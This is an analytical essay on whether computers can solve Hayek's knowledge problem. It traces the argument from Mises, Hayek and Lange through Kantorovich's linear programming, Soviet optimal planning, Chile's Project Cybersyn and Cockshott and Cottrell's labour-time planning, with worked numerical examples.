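# Can computers solve Hayek's knowledge problem? The argument from Oskar Lange to digital socialism

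## Hayek's argument and Lange's 1967 answer

In the socialist calculation debate, economists dispute whether an economy without markets for means of production, such as machines, land and materials, can allocate them rationally. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920. Friedrich Hayek, also an Austrian, later recast it as what economists call the knowledge problem. He argued that the facts needed to allocate resources are scattered among millions of people, keep changing, and in many cases have never been put into words, so no single person or office can hold them.

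The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that computers had answered Hayek's case against central planning. His essay "The Computer and the Market" came out in 1967, two years after his death, and people who believe that computing has made central planning workable still tend to start from it. The claim has since come back in several forms, from Soviet optimal planning to the dispute over AI in 2026. How well Lange's answer works depends on which of Hayek's objections one considers, since Hayek raised several and did not always distinguish them.

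### The debate before the computer

Mises's essay appeared in English in Pierson, Mises and colleagues (1935), *Collectivist Economic Planning*, a volume that Hayek edited. Mises accepted that a socialist government could know what it wanted, and could prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 800 without any calculation. He thought it would have difficulty choosing how to produce what it wanted. His example is a new railway that would make some goods cheaper to transport, but would take labour, iron, coal and machines to build and run. A private company can value the savings and the inputs in money and compare them. A government that has abolished trade in iron, coal and machines has no common unit for comparing the physical savings with the materials and labour used. It can still order the line, but only on "vague estimates". Mises thought that having a state coal trust bill a state iron trust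 would not help, since in his view prices form only between owners. He also rejected hours of labour as the common unit, because they leave out the scarcity of natural materials and treat all work as alike.

Mises made one exception, for an economy in which nothing ever changed. Such an economy could keep repeating the allocations it had inherited from the market and would not need to calculate. He thought no such economy could exist, but his opponents took up this case because they had a theorem about it.

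Vilfredo Pareto and, in 1908, Enrico Barone had shown that the prices of a planned economy solve the same kind of system of simultaneous equations as the prices of a perfectly competitive one. In bare outline, write p for the list of all prices, Dᵢ(p) for the amount of good i that people want at those prices, and Sᵢ(p) for the amount that producers supply when each uses the cheapest method. The economy balances when

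Dᵢ(p) = Sᵢ(p) for every good i.

With n goods there are n equations. Only relative prices matter, so the planner may set one price at 1. One equation then follows from the others, which leaves as many equations as unknowns. Ownership of the factories does not appear in the equations. Writing from the Austrian side, Huerta de Soto (2014) points out in *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* that Barone took the stock of capital, the techniques and people's tastes as known for the first forty pages of his article, and conceded only at the end, in passing, that nobody could know them. In Huerta de Soto's account, this turned a question about information into an algebra problem.

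Hayek replied in the closing essay of the 1935 volume. He admitted that the equations contained no logical contradiction and asked what a planner would have to do to solve them with actual data. Two machines of the same model count as different goods if one is more worn or stands in another town, so the list of goods would be almost as long as the list of individual objects. The planner would need a technical description of each, including the cost of moving and repairing it. The planner would also need every engineer's know-how, including the ability to find new solutions when circumstances change, which Hayek said was not "in existence" as a ready-made set of facts. Finally, the planner would need to know how much of each consumer good people would buy at every possible combination of prices.

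Hayek came to the arithmetic only after all this. He estimated that the number of unknowns would be "at least in the hundreds of thousands", with as many simultaneous equations to solve again at each moment, and said that nobody could do it in a lifetime with the means then known. Lionel Robbins, his colleague at the London School of Economics, had objected in 1934 that there would be millions of equations.

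Lange's "On the Economic Theory of Socialism" (1936–37) proposed finding equilibrium prices by trial and error instead of calculating them. The state owns the plants, while people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like. A central planning board announces prices for the means of production, and managers take those prices as given. According to the foreword to Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), the main Austrian history of the debate, managers must produce at the lowest average cost and set price equal to the cost of one more unit. The board raises the price of a good when stocks run short and lowers it when they pile up. Léon Walras, the French founder of equilibrium theory, had called this process *tâtonnement*, or "groping".

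An example with one good shows the method's appeal and a weakness. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2p units at price p, and plants supply 10 + p. Supply and demand match at a price of 30. If the board starts at 20, buyers want 60 units and plants make 30, so the board raises the price. It needs to know only the gap, not the formulas. If it always changes the price by k times the gap, each round multiplies the price's distance from 30 by 1 − 3k. With k = 0.1, that distance shrinks by 30% a round. With k = 0.7, the price jumps from 20 to 41, then falls to about 18, and the swings keep growing.

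Hayek objected in 1935 that almost any change in one price calls for changes in hundreds of others, in different proportions. In 1940 he added that much of heavy industry builds ships, premises and special machines to order, so the board has no stock of identical goods to watch. Lange took the criticism seriously, at least in private. Huerta de Soto, in *Oskar Lange and the "Competitive Solution"*, quotes a letter of August 1940 in which Lange told Hayek that he had shown "gaps in the pure static solution given by me" and promised an answer for the autumn. The argument had changed by the time Lange answered it, which Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, dates to the essay of 1967, a quarter of a century later.

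### What Hayek thought a planner could not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) set aside the number of equations. He granted that finding the best use of resources is a matter of pure logic for someone with all the relevant information, but denied that anyone could have all of it. A committee of experts might have scientific knowledge, but it could not have what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of temporary openings, and someone who knows that a machine is standing idle. These people can use this knowledge only if they make the decisions that depend on it or take part in them.

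Reporting to the centre does not solve this problem, because the centre works with statistics. Statisticians produce a figure by grouping together things that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek's alternative is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. The price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then move too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know the cause. Hayek compares prices to "a system of telecommunications".

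The same essay contains Hayek's most direct answer to Barone's theorem, although he aimed it at Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter had argued that consumers, in valuing goods, also value the machines and materials used to make them, so rational calculation needs no market for machines and materials. Hayek answered that their value follows from the value of consumer goods only for a mind that also knows all the conditions of supply. The equations prove that the facts, taken together, determine a solution, but not how those facts could be brought together.

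The shipper's knowledge at least exists somewhere. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) made the stronger claim that competition between firms uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown, such as which things are worth making, how scarce they are, and who can make them most cheaply. He justified competition in the same way as a race, which nobody would hold if they knew the winner. He also argued that much of people's skill is an ability to notice opportunities. They could not describe this ability to a government agency, and they can use it effectively only when prices indicate where to look.

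Hayek made two admissions about this theory. First, nobody can test it where it matters, because an observer who does not know the facts beforehand cannot tell how many of them competition missed. Only whole societies can be compared. Second, a market produces less than would be possible if all knowledge were available at one central point and someone could enter it "into a computer", though he thought no known procedure could reach that standard.

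These writings, with those of Mises and some later critics, contain at least five objections, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. The labels are this report's own, although Lavoie drew similar distinctions in a 1990 essay, "Computation, Incentives and Discovery", which P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* lists.

- The pricing objection is Mises's: without private trade in machines, land and materials there are no prices by which to compare ways of producing.
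- The computing objection is that there are too many equations for a planner to solve in time.
- The data objection is that nobody can gather the numbers that go into the equations in one place, or keep them current.
- The discovery objection is that some of the facts come into being only when rivals try things and buyers choose, so nobody can collect them beforehand.
- The incentive objection is that people who report to a planner gain by misreporting.

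The incentive objection is the least prominent in Hayek's two famous essays. He raised a version of it against Lange in 1940, observing that the board would have to check whether managers obeyed a rule about costs but would have no objective way to do so. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, whom Huerta de Soto quotes at length, later argued more bluntly that managers want survival, growth and prestige for their organisations, and will bend or evade rules that get in the way.

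In 1935, Hayek made a milder prediction about socialism than Mises, who had called it "the abolition of rational economy". He thought factories would keep running and output might even grow, but that it would be lower than a market would have achieved in similar circumstances, because planners would overbuild some industries and choose unsuitable methods.

### "The Computer and the Market"

Lange opens his short essay by recalling his scheme of the 1930s and says that rewriting it now would be much simpler. He would ask Hayek and Robbins "so what's the trouble?" and solve the equations on an electronic computer in less than a second. To him, the market, with its slow trial and error (tâtonnement), then looks like a computing device from before the age of electronics.

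The joke has a serious argument behind it. Lange's price-setting board was a servo-mechanism, a device that measures a deviation and acts to reduce it, as a thermostat does. An engineer could build an analogue computer, which represents quantities by physical magnitudes such as voltages, to make the same adjustments and so simulate a market. Lange argued that one could equally say the market simulates the computer, since the market is one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations and works by a social process rather than a physical one.

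He then compared the market and the computer as instruments that a socialist manager might use. The computer, he argued, is much faster and avoids oscillation. Real markets overshoot, as when farmers respond to this year's high price by planting too much for next year. Lange listed these "cobweb" cycles together with inventory cycles and the general business cycle. A market's adjustments may even fail to settle, whereas he thought the computer's construction ensured that its iterations would converge. Finally, the computer can try out prices without changing anyone's income, while every price change in a real market makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist.

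In the second half of the essay, Lange is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He conceded that no computer could handle some economic processes, because of the number of commodities or the type of equations involved, and that a large enough machine might cost too much. Planners would then have to fall back on the market. He also noted that socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets and saw no use in replacing them. Computers could forecast demand in these markets, but planners would still have to check the forecasts against what actually happened there.

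His last claim concerns investment. Market prices reflect present conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions by creating new incomes, techniques and sometimes wants. His example was television, where the industry created the demand for sets. For long-term plans, he therefore wanted the state to choose an objective, such as the fastest growth of national income over some period, list the constraints, and use mathematical programming to calculate future shadow prices (the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource). He wrote that the computer does not replace the market here, because it does something markets had never been able to do.

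Popular accounts of Lange's answer usually stop at the phrase "less than a second", as does at least one scholarly account. Huerta de Soto quotes the opening, combines it with the remark about the pre-electronic age, and concludes that Lange ended by "denying there is any need to bring in the market". Lange's passages on capacity and consumer goods contradict this conclusion.

### Does the essay answer Hayek?

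Lange was right that advances in computers would weaken the computing objection, but he was careless about the size of the problem. Solving 100,000 linear equations by ordinary elimination takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic steps. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s did about three million a second, so it would have needed roughly seven years, and Hayek's equations were not linear. However, most products are not used to make most other products, which permits large shortcuts, and computers have since become enormously faster. The essay has held up well as an argument about what people would one day be able to calculate.

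The point about convergence is weaker than it looks, because whether trial and error settles down depends on the equations and the rule of adjustment, not on the equipment. With k = 0.7 in the example above, prices would swing ever more widely on a computer, just as they would under the board. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods in which prices cycle forever under standard price adjustment. But with a computer, the planner can watch the numbers diverge, choose a smaller step or a different method, and begin again before anyone has traded. This deals with one of Huerta de Soto's criticisms of the original scheme, that either all trade stops while the board looks for the right prices or people trade at the wrong ones.

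But the rehearsal has a drawback that Lange does not seem to have noticed. The board in his 1936 scheme did not need to know the formulas for supply and demand, because it could check the warehouse for shortages and surpluses. A computer cannot do this, so someone has to enter the formulas first. The old scheme therefore met the data objection better in one respect, since buyers and managers supplied some of the missing information through their actions. In the 1967 essay, Lange gives up that source for everything except consumer goods and does not explain how the figures would reach the computer.

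Lavoie pressed this point hardest. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), who disagree with his conclusion, report his argument in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*. In their account, he held that the difficulty is that nobody can set up the equations, not that there are too many to solve. He criticized Hayek for mentioning "thousands of equations", because the phrase suggested to readers that better computers might be relevant. Lavoie had made a similar complaint about Fred Taylor, an American economist who in 1929 proposed that socialist planners keep tables of the "effective importance" of each resource. In a passage that Econlib (2012) reprints, Lavoie remarks that calculation is easy if one assumes that the tables already contain what competitive bidding puts into prices.

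Hayek returned to Lange in "Two Pages of Fiction" (1982). He criticized the passage in Lange's 1936 essay that lists the data a planner needs and treats them as available. Hayek argued that data "given" to an economist writing down a model are not thereby given to anyone in the economy. He also denied the common claim that he had retreated from Mises's claim of impossibility to one of practical difficulty. He had conceded only that the problem would be soluble if the planning board had all the information, and he thought that premise false.

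Lange was answering an argument that Hayek and Robbins had made. They raised the computing objection in print, with numbers, and he quoted them accurately on it. Even Austrians disagree somewhat about how clear their own case was at the time. Lavoie held that Mises and Hayek had meant the same thing from the start and only found better words for it. Kirzner (2018), in an essay first published in 1988, thought that their position became clear only during the debate. The texts seem to fit Kirzner's view better, since the idea that engineers discover solutions which do not yet exist takes up one paragraph in 1935 and is the subject of a whole lecture by 1968.

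The excuse fits what Lange wrote in 1936 better than what he wrote in 1967. By then he had admitted to Hayek in writing that his static solution had gaps, and "The Use of Knowledge in Society" had been in print for two decades. He replied to the objection that was easiest to answer. Two of his students, Włodzimierz Brus and Kazimierz Laski, came to a similar conclusion, writing in a passage Huerta de Soto quotes that Lange "never succeeded in confronting the Austrian challenge". They included their own early work in the criticism.

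Huerta de Soto goes further and says that Lange held to static analysis until his death. He overlooks the pages on investment, where Lange complains that the market handles only the static problem. Lange's television example is quite close to Hayek's lecture of the following year. Both men saw that present prices cannot reveal wants and techniques that do not exist yet. Hayek concluded that rival firms should find out by experiment, while Lange wanted the state to decide and to use shadow prices to keep the decision consistent.

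Those shadow prices can be no better than the guesses about future techniques and tastes that planners enter as constraints. The claim that markets had never done this job is also doubtful, since investors in shares make such guesses every day. Ludwig Lachmann, another Austrian whom Huerta de Soto cites, thought the real difference between capitalism and socialism was the freedom to buy and sell shares in productive resources. Still, investors often guess badly, and Hayek's argument does not show how much worse a ministry with a good model would do.

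## Soviet optimal planning and Chile's Project Cybersyn

The shadow prices in the last pages of Lange's essay come from linear programming, a method of maximising a weighted sum of outputs subject to linear limits on resources. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented it in Leningrad in the late 1930s to help a group of plywood factories. In the 1960s he and others tried to extend it to planning and pricing for the whole Soviet economy. Project Cybersyn, run by Chile's socialist government in 1971–73, used a computer to detect problems in state factories but did not calculate an optimal plan.

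### Kantorovich's method

In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich calls the start of his work in economics "rather accidental". In 1938 the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked him how to distribute raw materials among its machines to maximize their output. Gardner (1990) dates the request to 1937 and describes the task as cutting sheets with little waste, a related problem that Kantorovich also studied.

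The trust had five machines and eight kinds of material. At least one best plan lies at a corner of the region of feasible plans, so in principle one could work out every corner and choose the best. In a memoir excerpted in *Leonid Kantorovich*, Kantorovich recalled that this would have meant solving about a billion systems of equations. The true number is larger. There are 40 pairings of machine and material, and the plan must satisfy twelve equations: five for the machines' working time and seven to keep the eight materials in the required proportions. A corner therefore uses at most twelve pairings, and there are about 5.6 billion ways to pick twelve from forty. NeMoskva (2026), a Russian news outlet, gives a similar figure of 5 billion systems with 12 unknowns, and puts the gain in productivity at 5%.

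Kantorovich avoided the search by attaching a trial number, which he called a resolving multiplier, to each material. For any set of multipliers, it is easy to tell which material each machine should process. If the plan yields too little of one material, its multiplier goes up and machines switch to it. When the proportions come out right, the plan is the best possible. This is close to tâtonnement, but on paper. Van de Panne and Rahnama show in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that the procedure is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing the next variable. The American George Dantzig devised the simplex method, the standard technique for such problems, in 1947. Kantorovich's 1939 booklet, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, also covered building materials, arable land and freight.

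A smaller problem shows what the multipliers mean. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs and y stools, and the planners count a chair as worth 3 and a stool as worth 2. A chair takes two units of labour and one of wood, and a stool takes one of each. The workshop has 100 units of labour and 80 of wood. The problem is to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to

2x + y ≤ 100 (labour)

x + y ≤ 80 (wood).

Making only chairs gives 50, worth 150, and making only stools gives 80, worth 160. The best plan is 20 chairs and 60 stools, worth 180. No plan can be worth more, because x chairs and y stools are worth 3x + 2y, and adding the two limits together gives 3x + 2y ≤ 180. The weights on the limits in that sum, 1 for labour and 1 for wood, are the shadow prices. With one more unit of wood, the best plan becomes 19 chairs and 62 stools, worth 181.

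Now suppose the manager reports 60 units of wood instead of 80. The plan becomes 40 chairs and 20 stools, worth 160. The calculation is correct for the figures supplied, but it does not show that the manager has 20 more units in a shed, held in reserve for next year's target. This is a simple example of the incentive objection.

The result also depends on the weights. If the planners value a chair at 1 instead of 3, the best plan is 80 stools and no chairs. Labour is then left over, so its shadow price drops to zero, while that of wood rises to 2. Shadow prices measure scarcity relative to the weights the planners chose, so they cannot be independent evidence that those weights are right.

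Kantorovich wrote a first version of *The Best Use of Economic Resources* during the Second World War, but could not publish it until 1959. In it he applied the method to a whole economy and called the multipliers "objectively determined valuations". An enterprise that paid them for land, machines and materials would have a reason to economise on whatever was scarce. This was a response to Mises's pricing objection, since it showed that a planner can calculate prices for means of production that nobody trades. The mathematics works, but the planner needs the technical data for every plant.

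Another difficulty in the workshop example is that the shadow prices do not determine how much to make. At those prices, a chair uses resources worth 3 and sells for 3, and a stool uses resources worth 2 and sells for 2. A manager told to maximise profit earns nothing on either, and so has no reason to make 20 chairs rather than 40. The prices rule out wasteful methods, but the centre still has to set the output of each product. Where costs rise with output, prices do more to determine quantities, but the centre then needs to know how costs rise.

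### What the Soviet Union did with it

The Soviet Union used the method most successfully on limited problems with a clear goal, such as planning truck routes and cutting metal sheets. By one often-repeated account, the Yegorov railway carriage works in Leningrad cut its waste so much that it failed to deliver the scrap metal its plan required. The method had solved the factory's cutting problem, but the planning system still rewarded the factory for delivering scrap.

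Kantorovich's followers at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, founded in 1963, went further and proposed a "System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy". The centre would calculate shadow prices from a large model, enterprises would treat them as actual prices and pursue profit, and the centre would revise the prices as results came in. The government's 1965 reform borrowed a little of this by giving profit and sales more weight and charging enterprises for their capital, but officials still set prices from average cost plus a markup.

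Part of the reason was technical. The economists' models grouped products into broad classes, whereas an enterprise needs prices for particular sizes and grades. No one knew how to write down a single set of weights for everything the country wanted, either. A government friendlier to the economists would still have faced both problems.

The political objections changed over time. Prices for land and machines seemed to contradict Marx's teaching that labour alone creates value, and Kantorovich recalled an early opponent who associated the word "optimum" with Pareto and called Pareto a fascist. But by 1965 Kantorovich had a Lenin Prize for this work, so ideology cannot fully explain the resistance. The ministries and supply offices had a more lasting objection, because they allocated materials by order and would have lost much of their power if enterprises could buy what they needed.

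Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to start with the flow of information. In the early 1960s he proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS, with a main centre in Moscow, at least a hundred centres in large cities, and some 20,000 at enterprises and other local sites. He estimated that it would cost 20 billion roubles over about fifteen years. In 1970 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, and the Politburo approved a reduced version. Each ministry then built its own system, often incompatible with the others.

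Soviet telephone lines were poor and computers were scarce, so Glushkov's network would have been slow and expensive to build. But the Soviet military built long-distance computer networks for air and missile defence in the same period, which suggests that the leadership could overcome such obstacles when it wanted to. The historian Slava Gerovitch mostly blames the network's failure on officials who saw it as a threat to their control of information, and this seems right. Even a completed network might not have made optimal planning work, because it would still have carried false reports of wood stocks.

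### Beer's alternative

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other important companies, and was struggling to manage them. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's 2011 history, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, the state development corporation, invited the British consultant Stafford Beer to build a new system. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to management. Flores wrote to him in July 1971, and Beer arrived that November.

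Beer built his approach on the "law of requisite variety", which he took from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many responses as the system has ways of going wrong. A ministry can never have enough responses for all the problems of hundreds of factories, so it has to leave most of them to the people who work there. Hayek had reached a similar conclusion from his examples of the shipper and the estate agent. But Beer thought a well-designed organisation could coordinate the factories without a market.

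Stafford Beer's "viable system model" had five levels, loosely based on the human nervous system. In a state company, the plants formed the first level. The second passed information among them, and the third managed daily operations. The fourth planned for the future, and the fifth set general policy. Beer thought the same structure should recur inside each plant and in the state as a whole.

In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer proposed describing each activity by three figures: what it achieves now, what it could achieve with existing resources, and what it could achieve if managers removed the constraints. Suppose a cement plant makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80, and with new spare parts could make 100. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75. Its "latency" is 80/100, or 0.8, and its overall performance is their product, 0.6. Because the units cancel out, an official could view cement and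 textiles on one scale.

Beer's system needed only a few indicators per plant and a normal range for each, whereas a linear programme for the same factories would need every technical coefficient and a weight for every product. The system was designed to keep the factories stable and respond quickly to disturbances, and it did not calculate whether a different pattern of production would be better.

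The project had four parts:

- Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over a line, linking the enterprises to CORFO and the computer centre.
- Cyberstride was the software that checked each day's figures. It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as data arrive, to judge whether an odd figure was a passing anomaly, a sudden step or the start of a trend.
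- CHECO was a simulator of the Chilean economy, on which officials could try out long-term policies.
- The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, screens on the walls, and large buttons in place of keyboards.

When Cyberstride found a figure outside its range, it was supposed to warn only the enterprise concerned. The enterprise then had a fixed time to solve the problem in its own way. If it failed, the warning went to the committee for its industry and then, if necessary, to CORFO's management. Engineers set the recovery time for each plant, a task that Beer called "designing freedom".

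### What ran

Cybersyn's equipment was modest. The state computer company owned four mainframes and could spare time on one. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes the construction in detail, and its Spanish translation records that the team moved from an IBM machine to a less busy Burroughs when processing delays exceeded 48 hours. For the network, the team found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed.

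Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. The team planned to connect 30 enterprises by August, and by May 1973, 26.7% of the nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, were connected. Engineers visited factories, chose about five critical variables and modelled the flow of production. Beer described real-time control in his early reports, but enterprises sent data once a day, and the staff struggled to get managers to do even that.

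Medina found that the telex network was the only component the government used regularly. CHECO never got beyond experiments, and the team attributed its disappointing first results to out-of-date national statistics. A prototype of the operations room with very limited functions was ready at the end of 1972, but the room never went into service.

The rule about warnings also seems to have been mostly ignored in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending the results to CORFO each day without notifying the enterprises' managers. Telexes quoted in Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* show the computer centre alerting the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and a senior member of the project at the same time. The two accounts differ, but in both, the plant did not get the time it was promised to work on the problem before others were told.

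Late warnings were of little use to managers. In *Beer's ideas*, Berrisford repeats a story about a cement factory manager who foresaw a coal shortage and went to the mine to deal with it. Cybersyn's warning arrived several days later. The story is second-hand, but it fits Medina's finding that managers remained unconvinced and that the project's leaders had no authority to make them take part.

### The truck owners' strike

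In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government. Flores set up emergency command centres, and the one for industry used Cybersyn's telex room, where 20 machines ran at once. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. When enterprises reported fuel shortages, the centre passed the message to others that could help. Operators also tracked which roads were open and where raw materials were waiting for a truck. A CORFO official told Medina that the network had helped the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against a strike by 40,000 truckers.

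The government survived, although it also had to bring three senior officers into the cabinet. Afterwards CORFO used the telexes to compile a daily report on production and transport from data a few days old, whereas the earlier statistics had taken six months. This was probably the project's clearest achievement, and it needed very little computing.

When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government could still use the network to locate trucks and clear roads, but it could not protect drivers from attack. By then Flores had concluded that Cybersyn could do nothing about inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. On 8 September, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and the project ended.

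### The charge of technocratic control

When the press learned of the project early in 1973, Chilean opposition critics called it a means of surveillance, and British and American writers warned of centralised control. Beer replied that he was trying to hand power down, and that these were the "people's tools". He wanted workers to use the operations room and to build the models of their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than someone who had worked there all their life. He also argued that no organisation can survive if its parts are completely free, and called the opposition between centralisation and decentralisation "a myth".

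Raúl Espejo, a senior member of the team, warned Beer that cybernetics might serve repression if it considered control and ignored power. Beer answered that he could not write his next book in one lecture. The project's record supports Espejo's warning. The safeguards were organisational habits, which the staff had already bypassed, and engineers rather than workers built the models, using time-study methods that Medina compares to Taylorism, a system for tightening management's control over labour. Thomas argues that the leaders of Allende's government were not hostile to political freedom. This is a reasonable defence of their intentions, but the same equipment would have worked for a different government, and Beer received invitations from Brazil and South Africa, both then under repressive regimes.

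### What the trial can show about Hayek

Parts of Cybersyn ran for about eighteen months, during a financial blockade, rising inflation and two national strikes. Nobody can tell how the factories would have done without it, so Chile's economic collapse does not refute Beer, and the government's survival in October 1972 is weak evidence about planning.

The strike is one awkward case for Hayek. CORFO's operators found uses for trucks much as his shipper did for half-empty steamers, but with typed messages instead of prices. People on the spot could put at least some of their knowledge into words and send it to someone who could act on it. But for those few weeks, almost everyone involved agreed on what was urgent. In ordinary times a planner has to decide whether a truck should carry cement or cloth, and Beer's ratios, such as 0.6 for cement and 0.8 for textiles, don't show which load is worth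 more. Removing tonnes from the figures made them easy to display, but it also removed any basis for the comparison that Mises had asked for.

Cyberstride compared each plant's performance with its own past performance, so a factory that steadily produced something nobody wanted would not have triggered an alert. The discovery objection concerns such cases, and the project had no procedure for them. Even the easier task of reporting known quantities was difficult because some managers saw little benefit in it.

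Espinosa (2021), in *Salvador Allende's Development Policy*, traces later hopes of regulating an economy with big data and machine learning back to Cybersyn. Cybersyn is a weak precedent for these hopes because Beer's team never tried to calculate who should get what.

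## Planning by labour time, and whether it can be computed

In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), published soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed an economy that a central agency would plan in detail, with its accounts in hours of work. In a companion article, they argued that computers had become fast enough for the calculations by about the mid-1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union gave up planning.

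Their scheme requires less computation than a full simulation of the market. They agreed with Mises that planners cannot know how much people would buy at prices no shop has yet charged. Shops have to find that out by trying different prices, and the computer calculates only what it takes to supply the shops.

### Costing goods in hours

The labour value of a good is the total working time, direct and indirect, needed to make one unit. Planners calculate it from an input-output table, which lists how much of each product goes into one unit of every other. Suppose a unit of corn takes 4 hours of work and 0.2 units of steel, while a unit of steel takes 7 hours and 0.5 units of corn. With c and s for the two labour values,

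c = 4 + 0.2s

s = 7 + 0.5c.

Putting the second equation into the first gives c = 5.4 + 0.1c, so corn is worth 6 hours and steel 10.

With millions of goods this method is too slow, but planners can approach the answer by repeated substitution. They start with direct labour alone, which gives (4, 7). These values are too low because they leave out materials, so the next round adds them, valued at the first round's figures. Corn becomes 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4, and steel 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9. Further rounds give (5.8, 9.7), (5.94, 9.9) and (5.98, 9.97). Every two rounds divide the error by ten.

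The same table shows how much to produce. If consumers are to receive 80 units of corn and 20 of steel, the farms must grow 100 and the mills must make 40, because each industry uses up 20 units of the other's product. This takes 4 × 100 + 7 × 40 = 680 hours of work, which is also the labour value of what consumers receive.

Cockshott and Cottrell think labour values would lead to better choices of technique than market prices do. They compare two ways of digging a ditch at British wages of 1987. Counting the labour that went into the equipment and fuel, two men with pneumatic drills use 200 hours and one man with a mechanical excavator uses 175. But the contractor pays only £3 an hour for labour that produces goods worth £7.53. At that low wage the drills are cheaper, at £1,053 against £1,091.25 for the excavator, even though they waste 25 hours of labour.

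Mises objected that counting hours treats all work as alike. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that society produces skill, so the hours counted for skilled work include the hours spent on training. Their answer to his objection about natural materials is weaker. They chose labour because they think how people spend their lives matters more than any single natural resource, and they accept that energy might be a better unit if it were the overriding limit. In practice, several resources are scarce at once. Linear programming gives each its own shadow price, whereas labour values assign ore no value until someone mines it.

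Labour values also don't reflect when the work was done. Cottrell and Cockshott discuss a proposal by the economists Paul Samuelson and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker to mark up past labour by a factor of (1 + b)(1 + g) per period, where b is the rate of labour-saving technical progress and g is the growth rate of the labour supply. With b at 2% a year and g at 0.5%, an hour worked thirty years ago would count as about 2.1 hours. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that the correction matters for long projects, but they distrust discounting. Critics of one British government assessment had complained that discounting made the prospect of nearly free tidal power from the river Severn in thirty years' time almost irrelevant. Cottrell and Cockshott would rather leave such cases to political judgement.

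### Tokens and shops

Workers receive labour tokens for the hours they work, less a tax that pays for investment, public services and people who cannot work. They can spend the tokens only on consumer goods. Shops cancel the tokens on payment, so nobody can accumulate them to buy machines or hire labour. The planning agency allocates materials to enterprises, which do not buy them.

The marketing authority uses Lange's tâtonnement only in the shops, to find the prices at which consumer goods sell out. It then compares each price with the good's labour value. Suppose the 80 units of corn sell out at 7 tokens each and the 20 units of steel at 6. Corn sells for more than its labour value of 6, so the next plan includes more corn. Steel sells for less than its labour value of 10, so the plan includes less steel. If consumers as a whole spend 5% more tokens than the goods contain hours of labour,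 the authority compares each good's ratio of price to labour value with 1.05 instead of 1.

Alec Nove, a British economist who doubted that central planning could work, objected that the hours of labour in a product don't measure how useful it is. Cottrell and Cockshott agree, and use the product's shelf price to judge its usefulness instead.

### Seventeen minutes

Cottrell and Cockshott assumed that the Soviet economy had 10 million distinct products, based on an estimate by Nove. The first Soviet input-output model, built in 1960, distinguished 157.

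Solving n equations, one for each product, by ordinary elimination takes roughly n³ steps. At ten instructions per step, a mid-1980s supercomputer running 200 million instructions a second would need about 1.5 million years for 10 million products. Repeated substitution takes n² steps a round, so twenty rounds would take about 3 years. But most of the table of inputs is blank, because each product is made directly from only a small share of the others. If each has about 100 direct inputs, a round needs only 100n steps, and twenty rounds would take about 17 minutes.

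The estimate is convincing for the problem it describes, and an ordinary computer today would need perhaps a minute. The article leaves data gathering to an earlier text from 1989, in which Cockshott and Cottrell proposed a network of cheap personal computers running spreadsheets in every enterprise. In the book they add that firms already record most of what a planner would need. A firm's purchase orders show which inputs it uses, barcodes identify the products, and spreadsheet programs could send the details to the planners. This reasonably answers the data objection for routine quantities. It doesn't account for the engineer's ability to find a new method, which Hayek stressed in 1935, because purchase orders record only the method already in use.

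Cockshott and Cottrell address the incentive objection in their book. They expect managers to overstate their needs to have an easier life, but think the price rule would discourage this. A farm that claimed too much steel would raise the recorded labour value of its corn, lower its ratio of price to value, and lose resources. But as the authority cuts its orders, corn becomes scarcer and its price rises to match the inflated labour value, so the ratio returns to normal and the cuts stop. The farm ends up smaller but keeps its slack, and a manager who wanted an easy life might accept that.

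Machines have no retail price, so the book proposes a statistical test. Planners would check whether the prices of all the consumer goods made with a given machine tool fall below their labour values on average. The test would often miss an overstatement by the tool's maker. Suppose the tool accounts for 1% of the labour in each product, and its maker overstates the labour needed to make it by a fifth. The labour value of each product then rises by 0.2%. If changes in taste scatter prices around labour values with a standard deviation of 10%, planners would need about 10,000 products to detect this at the usual 95% level. Comparing several makers of the same tool, which the book also recommends, seems more promising.

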